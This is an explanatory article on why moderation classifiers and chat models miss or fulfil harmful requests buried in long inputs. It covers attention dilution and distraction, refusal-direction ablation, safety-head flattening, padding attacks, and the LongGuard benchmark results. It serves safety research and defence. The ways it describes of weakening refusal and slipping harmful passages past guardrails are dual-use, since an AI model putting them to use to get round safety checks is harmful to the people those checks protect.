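# Attention dilution and distraction as causes of weakened harm recognition in long contexts

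## What is the claim that long contexts dilute attention to harm?

Attention dilution is a proposed explanation for why large language models, and the classifiers that screen their inputs and outputs, sometimes miss or accept harmful content in a long text that they would catch in a short one. These systems use a mechanism called attention, which divides a fixed total of weight among everything in the input. According to the proposal, harmless text around a harmful passage takes up part of that total, so the parts of the network that detect harm receive a weaker signal.

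WildGuard-7B, a 2024 classifier that labels prompts and replies safe or unsafe, is an extreme case. In *LongGuard*, Chen, Wu and Hu (2026) surrounded harmful texts with neutral Wikipedia passages and varied the total length. WildGuard labelled 86.4% of the harmful inputs unsafe at 256 words, 13.7% at about 4,000 words and 0.1% at about 32,000 words. Dilution cannot explain all of the failures at 32,000 words, because about 40% of WildGuard's outputs at that length were not valid labels, and Chen and colleagues scored those as errors.

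Chat models can fail in a similar way. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) inserted 100 harmful requests, word for word, into the text of books and followed them with a neutral question about the contents. Gemini 3 Flash fully answered none of the requests without the book text, but it fully answered 45 when they were inside 64,000 tokens of it (a token is a word or part of one). This was the worst result among the 15 recent models tested. The average across all 15 rose only from 0 to 5, and GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no full answer at any length. An explanation therefore has to account for why some models fail and others don't.

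Papers on the subject often call the harmful passage a needle and the filler around it a haystack. A classifier like WildGuard is a moderation model, or guardrail.

### How an early passage reaches the verdict

A language model represents each token of its input as a long list of numbers, which researchers call the residual stream. The list starts out encoding little more than the token itself, and each of the model's layers then adds to it. Llama-2-7b-chat, a 2023 model that recurs in this research, has 32 layers. Much of the computation in a layer happens separately for each token. Only attention carries information between positions, and only from earlier tokens to later ones.

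Each layer contains attention heads that work in parallel (32 per layer in Llama-2-7b-chat, so 1,024 in all). A head computes three shorter lists for every token. The query encodes what kind of information is relevant at that position, the key encodes what kind the token offers, and the value holds the content to pass on. The head compares the reading token's query with the keys of the tokens up to that point and converts the match scores into attention weights, which sum to 1. It then adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and writes the result into the reading token's residual stream.

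The verdict comes from the decision token, the last token of the input. A moderation model produces "safe" or "unsafe" from that position, and a chat model produces the first word of its reply. The decision token usually isn't one of the user's words, because chat software wraps each message in a fixed template that ends with a few markers.

A harmful passage on the third page of a long document can affect the verdict only if some attention head carries information about it forward. The decision token can attend directly to the passage's own tokens. It can also attend, in a later layer, to a token shortly after the passage that took in the passage's meaning in an early layer. This relay makes dilution harder to measure, because a low direct weight does not prove that the information failed to reach the decision token.

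### The refusal direction and safety heads

After a chat model's main training on text, developers fine-tune it until refusal is its most likely reply to harmful requests. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect of that training inside 13 open chat models of 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through each model, averaged the residual stream for each group at the chat-template tokens after the instruction, and took the difference between the two averages. They then searched across layers and token positions for the most effective difference, which is the refusal direction.

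They removed the direction by subtracting each residual stream vector x's component along it: x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂, where r̂ is the direction scaled to length 1. Qwen 7B Chat fulfilled 7.0% of 159 harmful requests before the removal and 79.2% after. Llama-2 7B Chat went from 0% to 22.6% with its default system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), and without that prompt it fulfilled 79.9% after the removal. Adding the direction to harmless inputs made models refuse, and one declined to list the benefits of yoga.

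The result also holds for at least one model that writes out its reasoning before answering. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking*, Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2025) removed the direction they found in Qwen3-14B, which raised the share of harmful requests that succeeded from 11% to 91%. Adding the direction cut compliance with harmless requests from 94% to 1%.

The claim that there is a single refusal direction now looks too strong, though. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) reports distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal. The directions for safety and content-policy refusals lie closer to one another than to those for refusals over missing abilities or unclear requests, but steering along any of the 11 produces much the same trade-off between refusing and over-refusing. A reading along one refusal direction is therefore a usable but probably incomplete measure of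 the tendency to refuse.

Attention heads are among the components that write to this direction, and some matter far more than others. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety* by "flattening" heads. They forced a head to give equal weight to every token it could read, so that it still passed content on but no longer selected any. Flattening the single most important head for each request, about 0.006% of the parameters of Llama-2-7b-chat, raised the attack success rate (the fraction of harmful requests the model fulfils) from 0.04 to 0.64. In Vicuna-7b-v1.5, which is built on the same base model, the rate rose from 0.27 to 0.55. Most heads made a negligible difference. The few whose removal markedly weakens refusal or harm detection are called safety heads.

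A second finding from Zhou and colleagues bears more closely on dilution. When they chose one to five heads for a whole dataset and flattened their attention weights, attack success in Llama-2-7b-chat rose by 0.58 to 0.72. When they left the weights alone and scaled down the heads' output, it changed by at most 0.03. Where those heads attend seems to matter more than how strong their output is, as one would expect if a loss of attention weight can make a model stop refusing. But flattening is much harsher than dilution, because a head in a long input can lose weight on a harmful passage and still give it more weight per token than the filler.

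Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, did get large effects from silencing heads' output, but they silenced many more heads. They ranked heads by how strongly their output at the last token lay along the refusal direction. Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused a poisoning request when intact but gave a detailed answer when the top 50 of its 1,024 heads were masked. The two results are compatible if the remaining heads can compensate for the loss of a handful of heads but not dozens. Huang and colleagues also found that the eight highest-scoring heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat contributed less under jailbreak prompts (inputs designed to get past refusal training) than under the plain requests.

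### The causal chain

Chen and colleagues describe the failure of moderation models as a sequence from attention to output scores to behaviour. *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* proposes a similar sequence for reasoning models, called "refusal dilution". The hypothesis has four steps if the added text is counted as the first, and each step needs its own evidence.

1. Filler grows around a harmful passage. An experimenter has to keep the passage fixed, vary only the filler, and make sure that the filler is harmless and teaches the model nothing. (Many-shot jailbreaking breaks that last condition, since it fills the context with example dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests.) Total length also needs separating from the passage's share of it. Chen and colleagues built a control for this in which copies of the harmful passage, not Wikipedia text, fill the space.
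2. The harmful passage receives less attention. The obvious measurement is the sum of the weights that the decision token gives to the passage, averaged over all heads. Because the weights in each head sum to 1, some fall in that average is close to inevitable and proves little. Measurements in safety heads are worth more, as are those in retrieval heads, which pick out relevant tokens from a long input. So are measurements at tokens that might act as relays.
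3. The internal harm signal weakens. In a chat model the signal can be the component of the residual stream along the refusal direction. In a moderation model it can be the gap between the output scores for "unsafe" and "safe". The signal should shrink on the same inputs on which attention fell, and harmless inputs should show no matching change.
4. The moderation model misses the passage, or the chat model stops refusing. Here the evidence is behaviour on those same inputs, together with a check that the model still copes with ordinary tasks at that length. If it can't, the fault is broader than harm detection.

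All four quantities change with length, so they would correlate even if none of them caused the next. A better test keeps the text fixed, raises the attention weight on the harmful passage, and checks whether the model judges it harmful again. The head ablations do the reverse by damaging attention. They show that such damage can abolish refusal in short prompts, but not whether long filler causes the same kind of damage.

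### Dilution and distraction

A passage can lose attention for two reasons, and papers often call both "dilution." In the strict sense, attention dilution means that the passage's share of attention falls because more tokens divide the same total, without any single token being responsible. A proofreader with one hour can spend half an hour on each page of a two-page letter, but only a minute on each page of a sixty-page report.

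Distraction is a fall in the share because the head scores other content highly, or because the reading token's query now matches something else. Suppose the two-page letter contains a column of figures that doesn't add up, and the proofreader spends fifty minutes on it. The other page gets less time, even though the letter is the same length.

Arditi and colleagues observed something close to pure distraction in Qwen 1.8B Chat. They added either a string optimised to defeat refusal or a random string of equal length to the end of the same harmful requests. With the random string, the refusal direction stayed strongly active at the last token. With the optimised string, the eight heads that contribute most to the refusal direction shifted their attention from the request to the string, and the direction's activity fell to about the level of harmless requests. Dilution cannot explain the difference,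 because both strings add the same number of tokens. The experiment covers one small model and one optimised string.

Real filler can dilute attention and distract the model at the same time. The reasoning models in *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* work through a long harmless puzzle before they reach the harmful request. The puzzle adds thousands of tokens, but it also gives the model a task, which changes what information is relevant at each later position. If attention to the request then falls, the cause might be dilution, distraction or a mixture. Plain filler from an encyclopedia comes closer to isolating dilution.

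### Recognition, refusal and fulfilment

Saying that a model "failed" on a harmful passage can mean three things. The model may not recognize that the content is harmful. It may recognize the harm but not refuse. Or it may not refuse but still produce nothing a malicious user could use.

Language models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined activations in Llama-2-chat-7B, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and Qwen2-Instruct-7B at two positions. Activations grouped requests mainly by whether they were harmful at the last token of the user's instruction, and mainly by whether the model refused at the last template marker, the decision token. The team then took harmless requests and appended a question about whether the request could cause harm. Steering along a harmfulness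 direction, taken from the earlier position, pushed the answer towards yes, while steering along the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. Some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal but left the representation of harmfulness largely intact.

For the third link of the chain, this means that if activity along the refusal direction falls as filler grows, the model has become less inclined to refuse but may still recognize the harm. Showing that harm recognition has weakened requires measuring how the model represents harmfulness itself.

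A model that doesn't refuse a harmful task may still fail to complete it, especially when the input is long. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave tool-using agents harmful and harmless tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful tasks without the padding and nearly 40% with the full padding, but its score on harmless tasks also fell, from 80% to 40%. Grok 4 Fast refused less often as the padding grew, but its score on harmless tasks fell to zero. Because both models became worse at harmless tasks too, the changes in their refusal rates are weak evidence about safety on their own.

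The metrics in this literature each capture one part of the picture:

| Metric | Definition | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe recall | Fraction of truly unsafe inputs that a moderation model labels unsafe | False alarms: labelling everything unsafe scores 100% |
| Safe recall | Fraction of truly safe inputs that a moderation model labels safe | Missed harm |
| Non-refusal rate | Fraction of harmful requests that a model does not explicitly refuse | Whether the reply is of any use |
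| Attack success rate | Fraction of harmful requests that a model actually fulfils, as scored by a judge | Why the other requests failed |

The scoring method can also affect these numbers. Many studies detect refusals by searching the reply for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". When Huang and colleagues masked 200 heads in Qwen-7B-Chat, 46% of its replies were vague or noncommittal, and many of these opened with an apology for not understanding, which a phrase search would count as a refusal. Judges, usually other language models, avoid that mistake but need a threshold. Fu and colleagues count a reply as unsafe only if it scores 5 out of 5 for fulfilling the request, so a partly useful answer that scores 4 counts as safe.

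## Why would attention to a passage fall as text is added around it?

Every new token takes some attention weight from the tokens already there, because the weights in each head have to sum to 1. The amount it takes grows exponentially with the new token's match score, so a few tokens that match the query well can reduce a passage's weight more than thousands that match poorly.

### The passage's share

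A head converts match scores into weights with a function called softmax. If the reading token's query matches token i with score sᵢ, and the head can read m tokens, the weight on token i is

wᵢ = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(s₁) + e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_m)).

Only differences between scores matter, since adding the same amount to every score multiplies the top and the bottom of the fraction equally.

Suppose a harmful passage has n tokens and the filler has N. Every filler token scores s, and every passage token scores s + d, so d is the passage's lead. The passage contributes n·e^(s+d) to the sum and the filler contributes N·e^s. Dividing everything by e^s gives

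share = n·e^d / (n·e^d + N).

A passage of n tokens with a lead of d counts for as much as n·e^d filler tokens. A 50-token passage with a lead of 5 counts for about 7,400 filler tokens. It gets 94% of the attention weight when there are 500 filler tokens and 19% when there are 32,000. With no lead, its share falls from 9% to 0.16% over the same range.

| Lead d of a 50-token passage | Share at N = 500 | Share at N = 4,000 | Share at N = 32,000 |
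|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 1.2% | 0.16% |
| 2.5 | 55% | 13% | 1.9% |
| 5 | 94% | 65% | 19% |
| 8 | 99.7% | 97% | 82% |

The passage's share of attention is one half when N equals n·e^d. Well below that point, extra filler barely changes the share, and well above it, each doubling of the filler roughly halves the share. The halfway point is about 7,400 filler tokens for a lead of 5 and about 149,000 for a lead of 8. In the same document, one head's attention to the passage can therefore fall sharply within a few pages while another's stays high through a whole book.

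Starting from N = 500, adding about 212 tokens that score as high as the passage reduces the passage's share of attention to 19%. Adding 31,500 neutral tokens would reduce it by the same amount. Neutral tokens dilute attention, while the high-scoring tokens distract the head, but the resulting share is the same, so we can't distinguish dilution from distraction by measuring the share alone.

Real filler tokens vary in score, and the exponential gives the highest-scoring ones most of the influence. If their scores follow a bell curve with the same average and a standard deviation of 2, the average filler token contributes e², or about 7.4, times as much to the sum as it would with a uniform score. The passage's share at N = 32,000 then drops from 19% to about 3%. In *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, Hayase and Karakida (2026) prove more generally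 that how much a head has to sharpen its attention as the input grows depends on how many competing tokens score close to the maximum. For harm detection, the length of the filler therefore matters less than how much of it resembles what a given head responds to.

### How large a lead real heads can have

In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) fed about 4,000 tokens of program code to Gemma 2B and Gemma 7B, two open models from 2024, and measured the gap between the highest and lowest score in each head. The gap averaged 5.7 in the smaller model and 5.8 in the larger one. A passage's lead over the filler can't exceed this gap, so a lead of 5 is near the maximum for an average head. But the widest gaps were 14.8 and 32.7, so a passage could have a much larger lead in some heads.

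They also proved that attention must eventually thin out, which they call dispersion. If all scores in a head lie within a range of width δ, no token's weight can exceed e^δ/m in an input of m tokens. A transformer with a finite vocabulary can only produce scores within some fixed range, so the weight on every token approaches zero as the input grows.

How soon this happens depends on δ. With a range of 5.7, no single token among 32,000 can receive more than about 1% of the weight. With a range of 14.8, one token can in principle keep half the weight even with more than two million others present. The theorem proves that dilution occurs in the limit, but not that it is severe in any particular head at the lengths people use.

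In a small experiment in the same paper, Veličković and colleagues trained a model with a single attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. The head focused sharply on the largest item in sets of that size, but its attention spread out as the sets doubled in size, then doubled again.

### Sharpening attention

A head can concentrate its weight if it divides every score by a temperature T below 1 before applying softmax. Ordinary attention has T = 1. Halving T doubles every difference between scores, so a lead of 5 becomes a lead of 10. The 50-token passage then gets as much weight as 1.1 million filler tokens, and its share at N = 32,000 rises from 19% to about 97%.

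Sharpening attention by lowering the temperature doesn't help the passage against rivals that score exactly as high. With 500 neutral tokens and 212 such rivals, the passage's share is 19% at both T = 1 and T = 0.5, because halving the temperature doubles the differences between scores, and the difference here is zero. If the rivals score slightly higher than the passage, a lower temperature makes its share smaller. So a loss of attention looks more like dilution if sharpening reverses it, and more like distraction if it doesn't.

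The right temperature also changes with length. To keep 94% of the attention on the passage as the filler grows from 500 to 32,000 tokens, the lead would have to rise from 5 to about 9.2, or the temperature would have to fall to about 0.55. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the general rule that the lead needed for a fixed share grows with the logarithm of the length. It contrasts softmax with α-entmax, which can give low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero, so a fixed lead is enough at any length.

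In *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026), a temperature tuned for tables of 8 cards failed on tables of 48 or more, and one tuned for 32 cards failed at 256 or more. A temperature that fell with the logarithm of the number of competitors worked at every size up to 364 cards. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find documents in collections of around a million tokens to dispersion. The remedies it examines include multiplying scores by the logarithm of the collection's size.

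Setting the softmax temperature to zero, which puts all the weight on the highest-scoring token, can make attention miss the right token entirely. Veličković and colleagues point out that in longer inputs the highest score may belong to the wrong token, and the right one would then lose even the partial weight it gets at T = 1.

### Attention sinks

The example so far leaves out the first token of the input, which often receives more weight than any other token. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) found that beyond the first two layers, heads throughout Llama-2-7B attend heavily to the first token even when its meaning is irrelevant. They called such tokens attention sinks.

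Models depend on the first tokens of a text, but not on their meaning. Llama-2-13B had a perplexity (a measure of how badly it predicts the next token) of 5,158 when it could read only the latest 1,024 tokens of a book, and 5.40 when it could read the first four tokens and the latest 1,020. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks raised perplexity only to 5.60.

Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to the requirement that softmax weights sum to 1. When no token is relevant to a head, its weight still has to go somewhere, and the first token is convenient because every later token can attend to it. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a head in Gemma 7B that behaves this way. It attends sharply when the previous token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the first token. The first token's value vector is very small, so the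 head writes almost nothing to the residual stream when it attends there.

"Why do LLMs attend to the first token?" argues that attention heads that focus mostly on the first token keep a deep model from blending all its tokens together, and that larger models should therefore show this pattern more strongly. In the smallest Llama 3.1 model (2024), with 8 billion parameters, 46% of heads gave the first token at least 80% of their attention on average. In the largest, with 405 billion, 78% did.

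*Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) proves that softmax attention needs a sink for one simple task. The model has to output the average of the earlier tokens when a trigger appears, and zero otherwise. A single softmax layer can do this accurately only if it puts nearly all its weight on the first token whenever the trigger is absent. Attention whose weights don't have to sum to 1 can solve the task without a sink.

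Sinks also depend on the model's design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters from scratch. Adding a gate that let each head reduce its output depending on the current token eliminated the sinks with little effect on prediction. This is consistent with Ran-Milo's proof, since a gated head can stay idle without a sink. Sink measurements from Llama models may therefore not carry over to models with a different design.

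Suppose the first token counts for as much as 20,000 filler tokens, which requires a score about 9.9 above the filler's. The passage's share becomes

n·e^d / (n·e^d + N + 20,000).

With d = 5, the passage's share is 27% at N = 500 and 12% at N = 32,000. Both figures are lower than they were without the sink, but the share now falls by about half between the two lengths instead of by four fifths. This is because filler doesn't change the total much until there is a lot of it relative to the sink. The sink's share also falls, from 72% to 34%, in line with the finding in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) that a standard measure of sink strength tends to decrease in longer inputs.

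If the sink's value is close to zero, its weight shrinks the head's output without changing the proportions of passage and filler in it. In the example, the ratio of passage weight to filler weight is 15 to 1 at N = 500 and 1 to 4 at N = 32,000, with or without a sink. In that case, it might make sense to measure the passage's share among the other tokens only. But *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on models that process images and text, cites recent work arguing that the sink carries structured information about the whole input. If that is right, leaving the sink out would hide one way a passage can influence the verdict.

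### Neutral filler and rivals in retrieval

Researchers have tested this arithmetic more directly on ordinary retrieval, where a model must find one fact in a long text, than on harm detection. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) gave four open models from 2024 and 2025 a question, a passage containing the answer, and enough other passages to fill between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens. Some of these other passages repeated a few trivial sentences, and some were random passages from Wikipedia. Others, the hard distractors, were Wikipedia passages on the question's topic that didn't contain the answer.

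On Natural Questions, a standard question set, the repeated sentences lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score only slightly, from 89.0% at 4,000 tokens to 87.0% at 128,000. At 128,000 tokens, replacing a tenth of that filler with hard distractors lowered the score to 72.5%, and replacing all of it lowered the score to 62.0%. The first tenth therefore accounted for 58% of the drop caused by the distractors. Qwen3-Next-80B-Instruct, the largest of the four models, lost less but followed a similar pattern, scoring 91.5% with no hard distractors, 84.5% with a tenth of the filler replaced, and 77.5% with all of it replaced.

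Gao and colleagues then measured scores in the retrieval heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The answer passage scored 7 to 10 higher than the repeated sentences but only 2 to 3 higher than the hard distractors. These margins differed by an average of 5.83, so a token from a hard distractor drew about as much attention as 340 tokens of repeated text. When hard distractors made up a tenth of the filler, they drew about 97% of the attention that went to it. This is why the first few hard distractors do much more damage than later ones.

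In the worked example, a 50-token passage among 32,000 filler tokens keeps more than 60% of the attention weight with a lead of 7, but only 1% to 3% with a lead of 2 to 3.

Ordinary prose isn't always neutral, though. Among random Wikipedia passages, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct fell only from 88.5% at 4,000 tokens to 82.5% at 128,000, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 78.5% to 44.5%. Perhaps unrelated encyclopedia text still looks somewhat like an answer passage, which is also encyclopedic. Chen and colleagues also used Wikipedia text as filler in their tests of moderation models. It may be closer to neutral there, because a harmful request differs more from an encyclopedia article than an answer passage does, but that would need measuring.

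One of Gao and colleagues' experiments fits the formula poorly. They started with 131,000 tokens, about 26,000 of them in hard distractors, and removed only random passages. If random passages are weak competitors, attention to the answer should have recovered only a little. But as they shortened the context to 47,000 tokens, accuracy improved about as much as it did when they removed hard distractors from a context made up mostly of them. Either random passages compete more strongly than the repeated sentences do, or shortening the input helps for reasons largely unrelated to the passage's share of attention.

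Sharpening attention by lowering the temperature to 0.9 also failed. It reduced the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at every proportion of hard distractors. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the model having learned to work with scores at a temperature of 1 during training.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, measured both attention and errors in each of 126,473 trials on five open models of 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each input contained a statement giving the code for a noun and ended with a request for that code. The filler was either neutral (random numbers, random words or one repeated sentence) or a series of statements in the same format about randomly chosen nouns. By chance, some of those statements gave a different code for the same noun.

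Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct got 96% to 100% of the codes right with 8,000 to 32,000 tokens of neutral filler, but only 11% to 21% when filler of the same length contained competing statements. Most of the loss came from statements that contradicted the right one. In inputs of up to 2,048 tokens, the five models scored 97% to 100% when there was no contradiction and 25% to 52% when there was at least one. Statements that shared only the right one's format made almost no difference. At 32,000 tokens the competing filler contained about 50 contradictions on average, so contradictions largely caused the drop that seemed to come from length.

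Liu measured attention in the eight heads that attended most to the correct statement in a short input, recording the weight they gave it from the last token. That weight was between 0.51 and 0.77 in short inputs, depending on the model, and between 0.17 and 0.31 with competing filler. The logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in how much probability the correct code lost, whereas the logarithm of the input's length explained 2% to 8%. The performance of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct barely fell until the weight dropped to about 0.35, and then it fell steeply.

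These results support the idea that attention matters, but they're harder to apply to harm detection. If two statements give different codes for the same noun, the question has no single right answer, so some errors are inevitable. That ambiguity can't explain the whole drop, because one contradiction typically cut the probability of the correct code to about a quarter in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and an even choice between two codes would only have halved it. But the contradiction also gives the heads a wrong code to copy, which is a different problem from a weak signal. In inputs without contradictions, where losses were small, attention explained only 2% to 10% of the variation. Liu also didn't change the attention weights directly, so the results don't establish that the weights caused the errors.

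A book surrounding a harmful request contains nothing obviously equivalent to a contradictory code. The closest equivalents might be harmless text that safety heads score highly, such as a history of poisoning cases, or a new task that changes what the decision token's query matches. If harm detection worked like Liu's retrieval task, thousands of words of neutral text alone should do little to weaken it. But WildGuard-7B missed most harmful texts surrounded by about 4,000 words of Wikipedia. Either its relevant heads score harmful text only slightly higher than encyclopedia prose, or something other than attention causes much of the failure.

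### What the arithmetic leaves out

The formula describes one head at one reading token, and heads differ widely. According to Gao and colleagues, only about 1% to 2% of heads are retrieval heads, while nearly half the heads in the smallest Llama 3.1 model give the first token at least 80% of their attention. Average attention to the passage across all heads can therefore fall while the few heads that might detect harm still attend to it, or stay level when those few no longer do.

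An early token can also influence a later one indirectly, through the tokens between them. Barbero and colleagues derive an upper limit on how strongly the early token can influence the later one. The limit depends on a sum over all the paths between the two tokens, where each path contributes the product of the attention weights along its steps.

Filler that comes after the passage can't dilute the first step of such a path, because a token can attend only to what precedes it. If 500 filler tokens come before the passage and 31,500 come after it, a head with a lead of 5 still gives the passage about 94% of its weight at the token right after the passage. The decision token then has to attend to that relay among 32,000 others, so dilution can return at this step. But the relay may have a larger lead than the original words, especially if it already encodes that they are harmful.

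Even within one head, the signal depends on the tokens' values as well as their weights. Harmful tokens with large values could dominate the output with a 19% share of the attention, particularly if the filler's values point in many directions and partly cancel. Some loss of attention may also be harmless, since Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct reached Liu's threshold, where its answers began to suffer, only after losing about half of its usual attention to the right statement. The formula also leaves out the passage's position, which can affect its score, and can't explain losses that remain when experimenters hide the filler from attention.

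## Do moderation models miss harmful passages in long inputs?

Most of the moderation models that researchers have tested miss more harmful passages as inputs get longer, and the decline begins within the first thousand words of length. In the largest controlled test, the *LongGuard* benchmark, Chen and colleagues found that 13 models flagged an average of 76% of unsafe inputs at 256 words and 25% at 32,768 words. Much of that drop probably occurs because the harmful passage makes up a smaller share of a longer text, but the benchmark's main control can't establish exactly how much.

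### Unsafe recall from 256 to 32,768 words

Chen and colleagues took prompts and replies labelled safe or unsafe from 17 safety datasets. They inserted each one into English Wikipedia text at one of five positions, from the start to the end, and varied the amount of text to produce inputs of eight lengths. Beforehand, they removed every chunk of Wikipedia text that any of several moderation models labelled unsafe. Each of the 30,400 inputs keeps the label of the passage inserted into it, so a harmful request in 32,000 words of encyclopedia text counts as unsafe.

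The 13 models are open models of 4 to 20 billion parameters, released between 2024 and 2026. Two of them, both versions of Qwen3Guard, can also answer "controversial". Chen and colleagues scored those two twice, counting that answer as unsafe in a strict setting and as safe in a loose one, which makes 15 sets of results. Unsafe recall fell by an average of 50 points across the 15. Eight of them show the range:

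| Model | Unsafe recall, 256 words | 4,096 words | 16,384 words | 32,768 words | Change in safe recall, 256 to 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard-20B | 83.7% | 81.3% | 78.6% | 68.9% | −1.2 points |
| PolyGuard-7B | 91.9% | 87.0% | 74.4% | 50.3% | +10.6 |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 88.4% | 63.3% | 50.2% | 44.5% | +7.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B (strict) | 87.9% | 80.0% | 62.8% | 33.5% | +10.5 |
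| NemotronGuardV2-8B | 64.4% | 17.1% | 21.7% | 25.1% | −7.1 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 66.1% | 25.9% | 15.7% | 14.5% | +6.1 |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 41.5% | 6.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | +4.3 |
| WildGuard-7B | 86.4% | 13.7% | 2.3% | 0.1% | −26.8 |

Averaged over all 15 sets of results, recall fell from 73% at 256 words to 61% at 1,024, 44% at 4,096 and 23% at 32,768. More than half of this drop happened by 4,096 words, roughly the length of a long magazine article.

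It isn't clear why some models perform much better on long inputs than others. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard is the largest of the 13, but the second largest, LlamaGuard4-12B, fell from 55.5% to 7.3%. Writing out a rationale doesn't reliably help either, since GuardReasoner-8B and NemotronReasoning-4B both do this and lost 44 and 63 points. Fine-tuning must matter a lot, because LlamaGuard3, GuardReasoner and two of the Nemotron models all started from versions of Llama 3.1 8B, yet their recall at 32,768 words ranges from 14.5% to 44.5%.

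*LongGuard* describes the decline as monotonic, which is true of the average, but three models recovered slightly at the longest lengths. NemotronGuardV2's recall rose from 17.1% at 4,096 words to 25.1% at 32,768. Dilution doesn't explain this rise, because adding filler always lowers the passage's share of the text.

### Are the models just answering "safe" more often?

Safe recall changed little on average, which Chen and colleagues take as a sign that length mainly harms the detection of unsafe content. (Their text gives the mean change as −1.3 points, but their table averages to +1.3.) However, safe recall rose by an average of about 8 points in 11 of the 15 sets of results and fell by an average of about 17 points in the other four.

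The rises mean that most models became more likely to answer "safe" whatever the passage contained. In the most extreme case, ShieldGemma labelled every input safe from 16,384 words on, which gives it perfect safe recall and zero unsafe recall.

A general lean towards "safe" explains only part of the loss. At 256 words, LlamaGuard3 labelled 66.1% of the unsafe inputs and 7.9% of the safe ones unsafe, compared with 14.5% and 1.8% at 32,768 words. Suppose the model gives each input a harm score, and the scores for safe and unsafe inputs follow bell curves of equal width. Raising the threshold for an "unsafe" label until false alarms fell to 1.8% would still have caught about 39% of the unsafe inputs. The model caught only 14.5%, which implies that it also became worse at telling safe and unsafe inputs apart.

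Dilution could produce both effects. Some harmless passages set off false alarms because they sound dangerous, and filler would weaken that false signal just as it weakens a real one.

Invalid outputs caused the four falls in safe recall, because they count as errors on safe inputs too. Models other than WildGuard also produced them. At 32,768 words they made up 36.0% of NemotronGuardV3's outputs, 7.5% of NemotronGuardV2's and 6.5% of GPT-OSS-SafeGuard's. GPT-OSS-SafeGuard lost only 15 points of unsafe recall, and invalid outputs could account for more than 6 of them if they were spread evenly over safe and unsafe inputs. Invalid outputs don't explain the overall result, because the 11 sets of results with almost none of them also show an average drop of 50 points.

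Qwen3Guard-Gen's third label, "controversial", roughly shows how its judgement changes with input length. On unsafe inputs, this label made up 36% of the answers that the strict setting counted as correct at 256 words, and 69% at 32,768 words. In the longer inputs, the model changed its label for many passages from "unsafe" to "controversial" and for many others to "safe", as one would expect if the harm signal weakens gradually.

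### Share of the text or length?

As inputs in this benchmark get longer, the harmful passage always makes up a smaller share of the text. To separate the effect of length from the effect of share, Chen and colleagues ran their repeated-passage control on 8,800 inputs that contain only copies of a harmful passage.

| Text around the harmful passage | Unsafe recall at 256 words | Unsafe recall at 32,768 words | Drop |
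|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless Wikipedia text | 76.0% | 25.1% | 50.9 points |
| Copies of the same passage | 85.4% | 67.5% | 17.9 points |

These averages cover the 13 models, with both versions of Qwen3Guard in the strict setting. Chen and colleagues conclude that dilution is the dominant cause and that length itself causes the rest of the drop. If we subtract one drop from the other, dilution would account for about 33 of the 51 points, or roughly two thirds.

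That subtraction is too simple, because repetition adds evidence as well as removing filler. A 50-word passage appears about 655 times in a 32,768-word input. If a model had an independent chance of catching each copy, recall would approach 100%, but it fell. Length could therefore lower recall by well over 18 points, with the extra copies offsetting part of the loss. The effect of length could also be smaller, because some models may fail simply because hundreds of copies of one paragraph are unlike the text they normally process.

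Repeating the passage also puts a copy right before the end of the input, however long the text is. With Wikipedia filler, the passage is often thousands of words from the decision token. The repetition control therefore removes distance as well as dilution, and position affects the results in these tests.

Chen and colleagues also grouped the inputs padded with Wikipedia text by the percentage of words in the harmful passage. When the passage made up at least half of the text, models caught 73.7% of unsafe prompts and 83.5% of unsafe replies. When it made up less than 0.5%, they caught 31.7% and 33.6%. These results add little evidence for dilution, because the passage's share of the text depends almost entirely on the input's length. For example, a 100-word passage falls below 0.5% only when the input exceeds 20,000 words.

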